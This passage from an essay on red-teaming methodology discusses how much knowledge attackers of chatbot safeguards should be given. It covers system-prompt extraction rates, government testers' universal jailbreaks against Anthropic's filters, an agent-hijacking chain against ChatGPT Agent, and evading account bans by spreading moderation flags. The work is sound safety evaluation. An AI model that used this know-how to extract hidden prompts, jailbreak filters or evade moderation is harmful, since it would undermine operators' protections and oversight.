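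Pal and colleagues similarly appeal to realism when they say that a leak of Uber's verbatim list carries relatively low real-world risk. They don't explain why, but one reason may be that the filter outputs only "allow" or "block", so a customer can't get it to reveal its list the way they might get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. An employee could still copy the list, because Uber keeps all the lists in a shared registry that its product teams manage themselves.

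An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack. Pal and colleagues assume that the attacker starts without the system prompt, but they list extracting it as one of the attacker's aims. An attacker that succeeds can use the prompt for the rest of the attack, so a realistic test should allow this.

### How often system prompts leak

Many simple chatbots seem to reveal their system prompts to anyone who tries hard enough. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), studied 14,904 custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on top of ChatGPT, and found 92.2% vulnerable to system prompt extraction. This figure measures how many prompts attackers could extract, and they may have extracted far fewer.

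The 92.2% figure may also be a poor guide to a large company's chatbot. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), applications in OpenAI's GPT Store mainly consist of a hidden system prompt that governs most of their behaviour. Extracting that prompt reveals most of an application's design. The ride-hailing chatbot's system prompt would reveal the refund cap, but might not mention the filters, whose rules are stored elsewhere. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often filter rules leak.

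Leak rates also depend on what counts as a leak. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts any unauthorised reconstruction of the protected instructions, from an exact copy to a paraphrase, whether it takes one query or several. A paraphrase is enough for an attacker who wants to know about the refund cap, but an attacker looking for loose wording in a rule needs the exact text.

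Even a reliable estimate of how likely a filter's rules are to leak would not settle which attacker to assume. Suppose attackers achieve 5% of their goals without the rules and 15% with them, and the rules have a 20% chance of leaking this year. The expected success rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. But if someone posts the rules online, every attacker can read them, so the actual rate will be near 5% or near 15%, and probably never 7%. The operator therefore needs to know whether it could cope with 15%.

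### Access for government testers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given government testers far more information than an outsider would have. The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies described the work in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the testers details of its safeguard architecture, documented vulnerabilities, and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests. The testers also had early versions of its filters, the filters' scores, and models with none of the usual protection. Anthropic says the documents helped the teams focus on high-value areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

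The testers found several kinds of weakness in these filters, including a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works for many harmful requests. That discovery led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking the method. The testers also found attacks tailored to Anthropic's defences. They could have designed these from the documents, but also from the scores or by trial and error.

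OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, which tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI had details of the safeguards' design, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says real attackers would not have these advantages and some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

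Testers can also learn about a product's architecture by using it, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built, and OpenAI doesn't mention giving the team any design documents. The team found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

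The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details, but reports no results of its own. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, also refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements.

These accounts come from people in a good position to judge what helped, but no team with the same skills, time and models worked without the documents for comparison. The testers also had scores, unprotected models and months of contact with the companies' engineers, any of which could explain the findings. Both companies had a reason to present the partnerships as a success. A company could get better evidence by withholding the documents from one of two similar teams for the first few weeks and recording when each team found each weakness.

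### Matching the attacker to the purpose

An operator that wants to find and fix flaws should usually tell the attacker everything. A weakness found with inside information still needs fixing, and there is little point in paying testers to work out what the operator already knows. But a description can make an attacker concentrate on the wrong component, so it is worth keeping part of the budget for attackers that aren't given one. Flaws that both kinds of attacker find are probably the most urgent, because outsiders could find them too.

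To estimate real-world risk, the evaluator should give the attacker the information an outsider could get, including public documents and anything it extracts from the chatbot. If the operator is worried about disgruntled employees, it also has to test an attacker with an employee's knowledge. The test should include the limits a real attacker faces, such as account bans.

A full-knowledge test can still help with this estimate if the evaluator records what would have exposed the attacker. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably be noticed and eventually banned. That seems reasonable for someone with one account, but an attacker with many accounts could spread the flags among them.

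In a comparison of products, the attacker should know the same kinds of things about each one. Otherwise, the company that publishes more about its product faces a harder test. In this invented example, the numbers are the shares of goals that the attacker achieves:

| Product | With public information only | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A, whose filter rules are public | 12% | 13% |
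| B, whose filter rules are secret | 6% | 25% |

Product B looks safer in the first column and much less safe in the second. Both columns are accurate, since B is harder to attack until its rules leak. But if buyers see only the first column, A's maker has a reason to stop publishing its rules, and B's maker has little reason to improve its filter. An independent evaluator may not be able to produce the second column, because that requires cooperation from B's maker.

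Any report of a safety test should therefore state which documents the attacker had, whether it had the exact text or a summary, what feedback it got, and which protections the testers turned off. Labels like "black-box" or "realistic" are too vague. For example, a report could say in one line that the attacker had the current system prompt word for word, but not the filter's rules, and that account bans were off.

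If the budget allows, evaluators should report results for both an informed and a generic attacker, because neither result alone shows how much the product depends on secrecy. A cautious operator can then plan for the higher success rate, which won't always be the informed attacker's. If two full tests cost too much, evaluators can run the second attacker on a random sample of the goals, though this makes the estimated difference less certain.

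### The cost of disclosure

Sharing information with testers takes work. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI and met with it about once a week, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. Each shared copy of the documents could also leak. Such access is therefore easier to arrange for a few trusted teams than for every researcher who asks.

Publishing the information would let many more people look for flaws, but some of them would be attackers. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to work out who would find a flaw first. In the model, people choose which systems to examine. Some report the flaws they find, while others exploit or sell them and usually stand to gain more. Closed systems are harder to examine, so they mostly attract people who expect a large reward, and those people are more likely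 to be malicious. If there are enough potential hackers, the first person to find a flaw is more likely to exploit it in a closed system than in an open one.

The model covers computer systems in general, and some of its assumptions fit chatbots poorly. It assumes that when a well-meaning person reports a flaw, the flaw gets fixed. A software company can often correct the faulty line of code, but blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, and attackers can use the published rules to find them. The result also requires that at least some well-meaning people can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park say the result may not hold if everyone faces even a small cost, although they still expect open systems to be safer in practice.

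A company can also make its chatbot more open, in Park and Park's sense, without publishing the filter's rules. They count promising not to sue good-faith researchers, or paying for reported flaws, as openness, because both make a system easier to examine. The company could instead publish part of the information, as Pal and colleagues did with the lists for their test chatbots. Other researchers can then study how such lists fail without learning exactly what protects Uber's customers.
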